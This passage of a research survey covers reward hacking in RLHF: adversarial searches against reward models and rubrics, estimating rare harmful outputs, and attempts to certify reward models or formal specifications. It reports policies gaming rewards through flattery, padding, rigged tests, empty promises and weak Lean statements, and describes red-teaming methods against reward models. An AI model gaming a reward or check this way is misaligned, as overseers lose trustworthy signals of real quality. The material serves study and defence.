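Adv-RM prevented 60% of the rise in sycophancy but only 39% of the rise in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues blame shared bias, since two reward models trained on the same data will both overrate a flattering answer and so won't disagree about it.

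Their own method adds an auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is genuine. They alternate between training the auditor and training an attacker to get high scores without being detected. During the policy's training, the auditor cuts the reward for suspicious answers. The method did best on all three measures, although code gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. The auditor also stays fixed once the policy's training begins, so a stronger policy could learn to evade it.

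### Attacking a written rubric

Some developers replace the reward model's single score with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the answer meets. Rubrics also have gaps. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the only criterion is that the answer names Paris, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets the full reward.

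*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for these gaps before training starts. In each round, an attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack counts only if the checker gives full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair step then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

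Across nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out actual bad answers. The repairs added few criteria, raising the average from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some of the leads were small.

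The same language model serves as attacker, judge and repairer, so the separate judge is less independent than it sounds. A defect that this model doesn't recognize will survive every round. The search stops after three fruitless rounds, but these are weak evidence that no gaps remain. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding a real gap in each round would miss it in all three rounds one time in eight.

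### Would a real policy write gibberish?

A policy that starts from fluent language and is trained with a KL penalty seems very unlikely to end up writing nonsense. Whether this is enough reason to dismiss the gibberish attack depends on how well the fluent start and the penalty protect against it.

Under the exp(score/β) weighting, nonsense with a 26-point lead makes up more than half of the optimal policy's output if the base policy's probability of writing it is at least exp(−26/β). With β = 0.01 on the raw scores, that threshold is exp(−2,600). If the base policy gives each of 2,048 nonsense tokens a probability of one in 60,000, the whole answer has a probability of about exp(−22,500), which is far below the threshold, so the penalty keeps it out. But this nonsense was full of repeated fragments, which language models predict well. At an average of one nat per token, its probability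 would be about exp(−2,000), which is above the threshold, and the optimal policy would write nonsense almost all the time.

In practice, the better protection is that training has to find the nonsense first. No policy will write such an answer by chance, and the results for shortened answers suggest there may be no gradual path to it, since most of the reward comes only near the end. So the objection is largely right about this text. Developers could probably also screen out such text by checking the probability a language model assigns to it.

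Policies exploit reward models in ordinary training, as in the experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Beigi and colleagues. These results are the usual reply to doubts about gibberish attacks, but they don't show that such attacks predict exploitation in training, because the exploits were readable: flattery, padding, rigged tests and an empty promise to solve the problem.

Better evidence that odd-looking failures matter in ordinary training comes from fixing them. If they were irrelevant, fixing them shouldn't help, yet Adv-RM made training stable for longer. Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models to resist crude edits and irrelevant insertions. The most heavily trained version had a worse loss on held-out pairs than the ordinary reward model, but a language model judge preferred answers from the policy trained with it in 46.5% of comparisons. The judge preferred answers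 from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.5%, and the rest were ties. The effect is small, but greater accuracy can't easily explain it.

To predict a particular training run, a developer should start the attacker from the same policy, on the same prompts, and keep its answers readable. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does something close to this. Its search builds an answer word by word, choosing among words to which a language model assigns high probability. The search was much better than simpler methods at finding good answers that the reward model underrates, but only about as good at finding bad answers that the reward model overrates, which matter far more under optimization.

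A certificate that covers every policy must hold even for a policy that writes nonsense, so one nonsense string that the reward model overrates is enough to refute it.

### Reporting a search

"We attacked the reward model and found nothing" is almost no evidence by itself. A useful report includes:

- The attacker's access. Some attacks need only scores, while others use the model's internals. More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Against the ordinary reward model of Tamber and colleagues, word swaps suggested by a language model needed 49 steps on average, while swaps guided by the reward model's own gradients needed 94.
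- The budget. This should cover the attacker's training as well as its final attempts, and state the longest answer it could write.
- The success criterion. On the test prompts of Bukharin and colleagues, the synonym attack succeeded 19% of the time if the gold model only had to prefer the other answer, and 0% under the strict rule.
- The judge of true quality. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, human judges counted 83% of the attacks as successes. One language model counted only 24%, possibly because the same answers fooled it too.
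- New attacks after every repair, including kinds that the repair didn't use. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against gradient-guided swaps, and the success rate of those swaps fell from 95% to 68%. The swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%.

Liu and colleagues repaired their reward models by editing the final layer, which raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21 percentage points. They didn't search the edited models for new failures or train a policy against them, so we don't know whether the models became harder to exploit.

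A developer can also test the search by planting flaws in a copy of the reward model, such as a large bonus for some unusual phrase, and checking whether the attacker finds them. An attacker that misses most of the planted flaws isn't worth running on the real model. If the attacker finds all of 20 planted flaws, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 14% of flaws of that kind. If it then finds nothing in the real model, that is some evidence that the model has no such flaws, though real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

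## Can the probability of errors too rare to sample be estimated?

An adversarial search can show that a failure exists, but not how often a policy would produce it. Rare-event methods estimate the total probability of all failures under a stated distribution, which places them between average-case and worst-case analysis.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formalizes this problem as low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property, over a given distribution of inputs, even when that probability is too small for ordinary sampling to measure. If 65,536 random draws contain no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in 22,000. This bound is the same whether the true rate is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰.

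### Drawing failures on purpose

Importance sampling draws failures more often than they really occur, then corrects for having done so:

1. Build a second distribution, called the proposal, that produces failures much more often than the policy does.
2. Draw answers from the proposal and label each one as a failure or not.
3. Give each failure y the weight p(y)/q(y), where p is its probability under the policy and q its probability under the proposal.
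4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of draws.

Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's answers is a failure. The proposal is the same policy, except that half of its answers are failures, in their original proportions. Each failure is then 50,000 times as likely as before, so its weight is 1/50,000, or 0.00002. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about 500 failures, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 100 million draws to be as precise.

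The method can fail badly if the proposal misses some of the failures. Suppose half of the failures are of a second kind, which the proposal and the policy each produce once in 200,000 answers. In 99.5% of samples of 1,000 draws, this kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5%, one answer with a weight of 1 pushes the estimate to about 0.001, a hundred times too high. The average over many repetitions is still exactly right, but a developer usually has only one estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and warn that the weights in a sample can't certify that the proposal covers failures nobody has drawn.

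A good proposal greatly reduces the number of answers needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often safety-trained language models comply with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose its most probable next word, but when it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Using an altered copy of each model as the proposal, the researchers matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

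They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.15% for a paraphrase. Direct sampling can't check the smaller figure, but it confirmed the general pattern. In a test of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B with 100 answers each, 11% of the original requests produced a harmful answer, compared with 61% of their worst paraphrases. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts.

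Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small language models. On their most easily verified events, for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 draws per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 direct draws would almost certainly not include the event at all.

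A proposal distribution built for one definition of failure may not suit another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimated how often a small model's stories would exceed a toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples to estimate how often they would exceed a lower one. Two proposal-based methods underestimated this second probability by 58% and 61%.

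The alternative method draws only from the original model. It pauses partway through the answers, copies unfinished ones that seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. With the lower threshold, its error was between 1% and 14%, but it improved efficiency less. In the main comparison, its best versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

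### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling needs examples of failure, which may be impossible to find even when their probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but if we treat outputs as random, the probability of getting that output is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

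For language models, they tried extrapolating from activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Choose a direction that matters for the failure. Split each recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones.
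4. Count the share of artificial activations that would produce the failure.

Suppose a failure requires both a large part and a large remainder, and each occurs on one in 10,000 inputs. If the two are independent, the failure rate is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no failures, but it would contain about six or seven large parts and as many large remainders, enough to estimate the failure rate roughly.

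The estimate is too low if a large part and a large remainder tend to occur together. For example, if 1% of inputs with a large part also have a large remainder, the true failure rate is one in a million, a hundred times the estimate. The sample would still have only a 6% chance of containing a failure.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by modern standards. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and they established these by running 4.3 billion inputs. Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

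loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

This is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The averages for the four-layer model were:

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The best single guess for all tokens | 2.62 |
| Fitting a Gaussian to the target token's lead or deficit | 2.48 |
| Recombining activations | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, choosing each input token independently | 1.92 |
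| Importance sampling, choosing input tokens jointly | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its lowest average loss still matches that of an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. These results also include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that doesn't need this correction. It stays finite when an estimate is zero, and the user can choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This matters because importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while recombining activations tended to overestimate their probability.

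They also tried a method that approaches the failure in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. Eight stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, for example, give a probability of one in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than recombination on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because its estimates were usually too high. For a safety decision, an overestimate is often better than an underestimate, but recombination isn't guaranteed to always overestimate.

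Even the probabilities treated as true in these tests are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their approach as "not a formal safety-certification method", partly because the activations it finds may not correspond to any real input.

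### Extrapolating from the largest scores

Extreme-value forecasting uses the worst cases in a small test to predict the worst cases in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring the probability p that each test prompt produces a bad answer. This can be informative even if no bad answer appears, because a language model assigns a probability to any given sentence. They then convert each probability to a score:

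ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows three shapes for the far tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the shape for which, at high scores,

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to shares too small to observe.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a line on which the top 1% of prompts have p above 0.01% and the top 0.1% have p above 0.1%. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so making the share ten times smaller adds 0.29 to the score. Two more such steps give a score of −1.36 for the top 0.001%, which corresponds to p = 2.1%. The worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore produce the bad answer about once in 50 tries.

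The forecast depends heavily on the slope a. All three lines in this table put the top 0.1% of prompts above p = 0.1%:

| Slope | Top 1% (within the test) | Top 0.01% | Top 0.001% | Top 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10.3 | 0.018% | 0.40% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| −8.0 | 0.010% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| −4.5 | 0.001% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 22% |

The line with the lowest probability for the top 1% gives the most alarming forecast because its probabilities rise fastest. Only ten prompts determine the slope, so a few unusual ones can change the forecast several-fold.

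Jones and colleagues tested their method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this task, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

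Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the prompts always came from the same source.

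### Applying the methods to reward models

All of this evidence concerns the outputs of language models, so applying it to reward models is an inference. For a reward model, a failure is an answer whose score exceeds its true reward by more than some margin. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model could supply the score in their method, but the method would then estimate only how often scores are high, whether or not the answers deserve them. Recombining a reward model's activations has the same limitation, because the activations determine the score but not the true reward.

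Importance sampling looks more promising. Wu and Hilton point out that any search for failures can become an importance sampling method if the probability ratios can be computed. A policy trained to fool the reward model could therefore serve as the proposal distribution. Gibberish attacks would add little to the estimate, because reweighting gives a weight close to zero to any answer that the base policy would almost never write.

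Each answer drawn from the proposal needs a trusted label. At an hour per label, the 1,000 draws in the importance sampling example would take one person about six months, compared with 50,000 years for the equivalent 100 million direct draws. But the labels on ordinary answers would have to be almost perfect. The proposal gives ordinary answers half their usual probability, so each has a weight of 2. If a reviewer wrongly labels one of them a failure, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 200 times the true failure rate. Missing one real failure lowers the estimate by only 0.2% of its value. Reviewers should recheck any supposed failure with a large weight.

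Tail extrapolation assumes that no new kind of error begins beyond the observed range. Suppose people label 1,000 answers from the base policy, and the reward model overrates 1% of them by more than 1 point and 0.1% by more than 1.5 points. If the logarithm of the share falls linearly as the size of the error increases, one in 100,000 answers should be overrated by more than 2.5 points. Now suppose one in 100,000 answers is of a different kind, which the reward model overrates by 8 points. The labelled sample has a 99% chance of containing none of these, and in that case nobody could tell from its ten largest errors that such answers exist.

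Any estimate also applies only to the stated prompts and policy. Because optimization changes the policy, the developer needs a new estimate for the optimized policy unless a limit on density ratios extends the original estimate to it.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

Developers could also train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training. With importance sampling, lowering the estimate means finding failures and training the model on them, which is essentially adversarial training. An estimate based on activations could fall without anyone finding a failure, so it might help with failures that no search can find. A reward model would be trained to reduce the estimated probability that it overrates an answer, again using trusted labels.

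Training against such an estimate is again subject to Goodhart's law. The recombination method, for example, assumes that two parts of an activation are independent. Training could lower its estimate by making large values of each part rarer but more likely to occur together, and the true failure rate might not fall. Wu and Hilton didn't train any models this way, so it is unclear how serious this problem would be.

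## Can a reward model be certified against every policy?

A certificate that covers every policy has to bound the worst-case error. Suppose scores and true rewards both run from 0 to 1, and every answer's score is within b of its true reward. The top-scoring answer is then at most 2b worse than the best one, however hard a developer optimizes. This guarantee is strong when b is 0.1 but worthless when b is 0.5, because 2b then covers the full range of rewards. Even a reward model that scores every answer at 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the true reward.

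No test can directly establish a bound on a reward model's error that holds for every policy, because there are too many possible answers to check. A 60,000-token vocabulary allows about 10²³⁸⁹ answers of 500 tokens. The developer has the reward model's parameters, but a proof would have to relate them to the true reward, which nobody has written down.

It might be enough to certify a weaker property, that the reward model never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. Errors in the size of the scores would then do no harm.

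### Scores that never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. A tie under one function doesn't count as a reversal.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, the score and the owner's true reward are an unhackable pair, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the score counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

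Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.1, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, even though always cleaning the kitchen is worth ten times as much on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies is rich enough, a score can be unhackable only if it orders all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions rates all policies equally. A prompt with three possible answers shows why:

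| Answer | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

This reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, but it can still give a higher score to a policy with a lower true reward. A policy that always gives B has a score of 7 and a true reward of 4, while a policy that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has a score and a true reward of 5.5.

The proof generalizes this example:

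1. Mix the best policy with the worst one. As the share of the best policy grows, the score and the true reward both rise steadily from minimum to maximum.
2. Take any other policy and find the mixture that equals it in true reward, and the mixture that equals it in score. For "always B", these contain 40% and 70% of the best policy.
3. If the two shares differ, a mixture halfway between them (here 55%) reverses the ranking.
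4. In an unhackable pair, the shares must therefore be the same for every policy, so both functions order all policies identically.

For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, the score and the true reward rank all policies identically only if the score equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

Restricting the policies does not always help, because the theorem applies to any set that contains a policy together with all small variations on it. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of all policies whose score is close to the maximum and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric version, in which a pair is hackable within such a set if some small change to a policy raises the score and lowers the true reward.

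With a finite list of policies, the result reverses, and every true reward has an imperfect but unhackable stand-in. One way to find a stand-in is to change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the policies tie, and a tie doesn't make the stand-in hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in this theorem by excluding some degenerate lists. However, the theorem doesn't imply that a developer's own reward model is one of the safe stand-ins. For a list of 100 saved checkpoints, the developer could check this by measuring each checkpoint's true reward, but those measurements would already identify the best checkpoint.

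Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from it. The reward model in the table is hackable, yet optimizing harder against it never lowers true reward, with either best-of-N or exp(score/β) weighting. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high true reward, which optimization is unlikely to find. Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs only if a policy optimized for the score ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

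### Measuring the distance to the true reward

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, a natural next step is to measure how far a reward model is from it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances between reward functions. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". For a chatbot that gives single replies, one version works like this:

1. For each prompt, subtract the average over all answers. This removes differences that can't affect the ordering of policies.
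2. Divide by the gap between the best and worst policies, so that the units don't matter.
3. Find the largest difference between the two standardized functions on any answer.

In the three-answer example, the standardized true rewards of A, B and C are 0.53, −0.07 and −0.47, and the standardized scores are 0.43, 0.13 and −0.57. The largest difference is 0.2, on answer B.

This distance limits the damage from optimization. If a developer replaces one policy with another whose score is at least as high, the true reward can fall only when the score was too low for the old policy or too high for the new one. Each of these errors is at most 0.2, so the loss is at most 40% of the full range of true reward. The actual worst case is a 30% loss, which occurs when a policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time is replaced by one that always gives B.

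Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance in the family has constants L and U such that

L × distance ≤ worst-case loss / range of true reward ≤ U × distance

The upper bound guarantees that the loss is small when the distance is small, and the lower bound guarantees that some pair of policies would produce a large loss when the distance is large. Any other distance with both properties agrees with these distances up to constant factors.

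Those constants depend on the environment, and they can hide rare errors. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives one of the worst answers the top score. If step 3 uses the root-mean-square difference instead of the largest difference, and step 2 is changed to match, this error adds only a few thousandths to the distance. But the possible loss is the whole range of true rewards, so U must be in the hundreds.

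In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, versus 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure. Estimates were much rougher for a simulated robot arm. Two reward functions that order all policies identically should have a distance of zero, but noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimates still ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order of distance from the original.

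In practice, developers can't do this calculation because it needs the true reward, and if they had that, they wouldn't need a reward model. Researchers can use STARC distances to study learning methods in settings where they define the true reward themselves. Developers can also compare two reward models. If the distance between them is 0.4, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward. A distance of zero would show only that they agree, perhaps because they make the same mistakes.

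### A short exam for an agent

Comparing whole reward functions may be more than is necessary. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that an agent passes only if its goals match a person's. By a match they mean that every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward is also optimal under the person's. They prove that such a test can be exact under three assumptions:

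- The person can state their reward function exactly.
- Both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.
- The agent is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximize its own reward.

Each case where the person considers one action better than another rules out some of the weights the agent might have. Many of these constraints are redundant, so a few questions can cover them all. In one example, a robot crosses an island to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot that uses these features. The first tests whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the second tests whether it would rather cross land than water.

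The assumption about features requires both the reward model and the person's true reward to be weighted sums of the same features. Neural reward models meet the first requirement because their final layer computes a weighted sum, as Brown and colleagues point out, but the true reward may not be a weighted sum of those features. If no feature in the network distinguishes real court cases from invented ones, no choice of weights will make the reward model score them correctly, and a test of the weights would miss the problem.

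Assuming rationality is less of a problem for the reward model, which always ranks the higher-scoring answer first. However, the theorem concerns optimal policies, and developers deploy policies that are still far from optimal under the reward model. A tester who can only observe a policy's behavior cannot verify it exactly, because the policy might act differently the next time the same situation arises.

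The remaining assumption fails for real people. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built tests from preferences between pairs of routes. When a program with an exact hidden reward function supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with human preferences, accuracy was 72%.

More data may not fix this if the statistical model of human choice is wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related problem of inferring people's goals from their actions. Different goals can produce the same behaviour, and any realistic model of how goals lead to behaviour is partly wrong. The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies how people choose, so the same worry applies to comparisons.

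Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to approximately verify a rational agent across every environment with the same states and reward function, without any assumption about features. But the tester must be able to build any test environment and see the agent's entire optimal policy in it. For a language model, one such question would mean reading its behaviour on every possible prompt.

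### Certifying the direction of a training update

Other methods do guarantee narrower properties of neural reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) certify one step of training. In their algorithm, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, and the sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the answer more or less likely.

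They calculate how much the weights in the reward model's last layer could change before this sign flips:

radius = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

Suppose two answers have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, and each is at a distance of 2 from the average features, so their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. The method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with the least favourable value that a weight change of a chosen size could produce. For a change of size 0.1, the advantages become 0.4 and −0.1, so training still reinforces the first answer but discourages the second.

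The formula is exact when only the last layer changes. But it measures how sensitive the sign is, and an insensitive sign can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that strongly favours flattery would give flattering answers a large radius. In the experiments, though, answers with larger radii agreed more often with the gold model.

The table shows how often the gold model rated a policy's answer above a human-written reference. "Best rival" is the best of three other methods for preventing overoptimization.

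| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
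| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, although some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers tuned every method using the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have. With a very small KL penalty, true reward collapsed despite the certificates.

### Guarding against a stated set of true rewards

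Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, deal with the unknown true reward by considering many candidates at once. They take every reward function that has a correlation of r with the score on the base policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Measured in standard deviations, they prove that

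gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in score) − √(1 − r²) × √(C − 1 − (gain in score)²)

where C is the coverage coefficient. This is the exact worst case over the set, so correlation alone can't give a better guarantee. In the earlier example of best-of-10 with a correlation of 0.9, it raises the guaranteed gain from the 0.71 that Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives to 0.78. But the two formulas reach zero at the same point, so the new one also guarantees no gain by N = 60.

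The theorem requires the true reward to be in the set and the policy to do only things the base policy sometimes does. Outside the base policy's behaviour, a reward function in the set can be arbitrarily bad. The developer also has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

The method was tested in five settings, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and a language model. It had better worst-case results than the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues, but its true reward was only competitive. The method trains for worst-case performance, so the comparison on true reward is more informative. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features left out of training.

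### Proving that small changes don't matter

Formal verification of neural networks usually starts from one input and proves that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a small region around it. This is a worst-case guarantee because it covers all of the infinitely many inputs in that region, not just a sample. The field holds an annual competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), most of the progress has been on simpler designs than the transformers that underlie language models. Work on transformers has focused on robustness to altered inputs.

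A proof of this kind could show that no allowed rewording of a particular answer changes its score by more than 0.1. This would be useful because *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of answers to mathematics problems could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The paper proposes training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This also made the model more robust to other kinds of change, but the improvement is empirical, not proven.

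Even a proof of stability would cover only answers close to the chosen ones, and optimization can produce answers far from them. Stable scores can also be wrong, since a reward model that overrates an empty promise to solve a problem may overrate every paraphrase of that promise by the same amount.

### What would the proof be about?

All these proofs concern properties that can be stated mathematically, such as the sign of an advantage or the size of a change in score. A proof that a reward model never seriously overrates an answer would need a mathematical statement of how good each answer is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees built from three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks one against the other. It notes that specifying "cause no harm" would require formal definitions of harm and causation. Developers train reward models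 because they lack such definitions for helpfulness or tact. If they had a complete definition, they could optimize the policy against it directly.

The problem remains even in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers exactly, because it checks them only against a formal statement, which may not match the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. It gives three versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. One is faithful to the theorem. Another omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. The third swaps two phrases, which leaves only the statement that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true,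 because x can be y itself. A policy rewarded for proving this version would get full reward without proving the intended theorem.

Something similar happened in November 2025 with a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told Lean users that an AI system called Aristotle had proved it, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem as stated followed from a known result. Aristotle's proof of this weaker version was correct. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, number 978, where repeated attempts to formalize it showed that the original question needed several extra conditions.

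Software verification has the same weakness, because a verifier can certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak (*Verus-SpecGym*, 2026). *SWE-Proof* (2026) had language models write specifications for repairs to real software. Of these specifications, 42.5% failed because they covered too little of the task, though what they did cover was mostly right.

Checking a specification still depends on human judgement. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) automates part of the check. One language model translates the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original request, and another judges whether the translation means the same as the request. Like a reward model, that judge is a learned substitute for human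 judgement, and a policy trained to satisfy it could learn to exploit its errors.

A formal specification still has a large practical advantage over a reward model. It is usually short, and experts can examine it as carefully as they like before optimization begins. Once it is right, the verifier applies it correctly to every answer any policy produces. A reward model makes a new prediction for each answer, including answers unlike any that people have judged.
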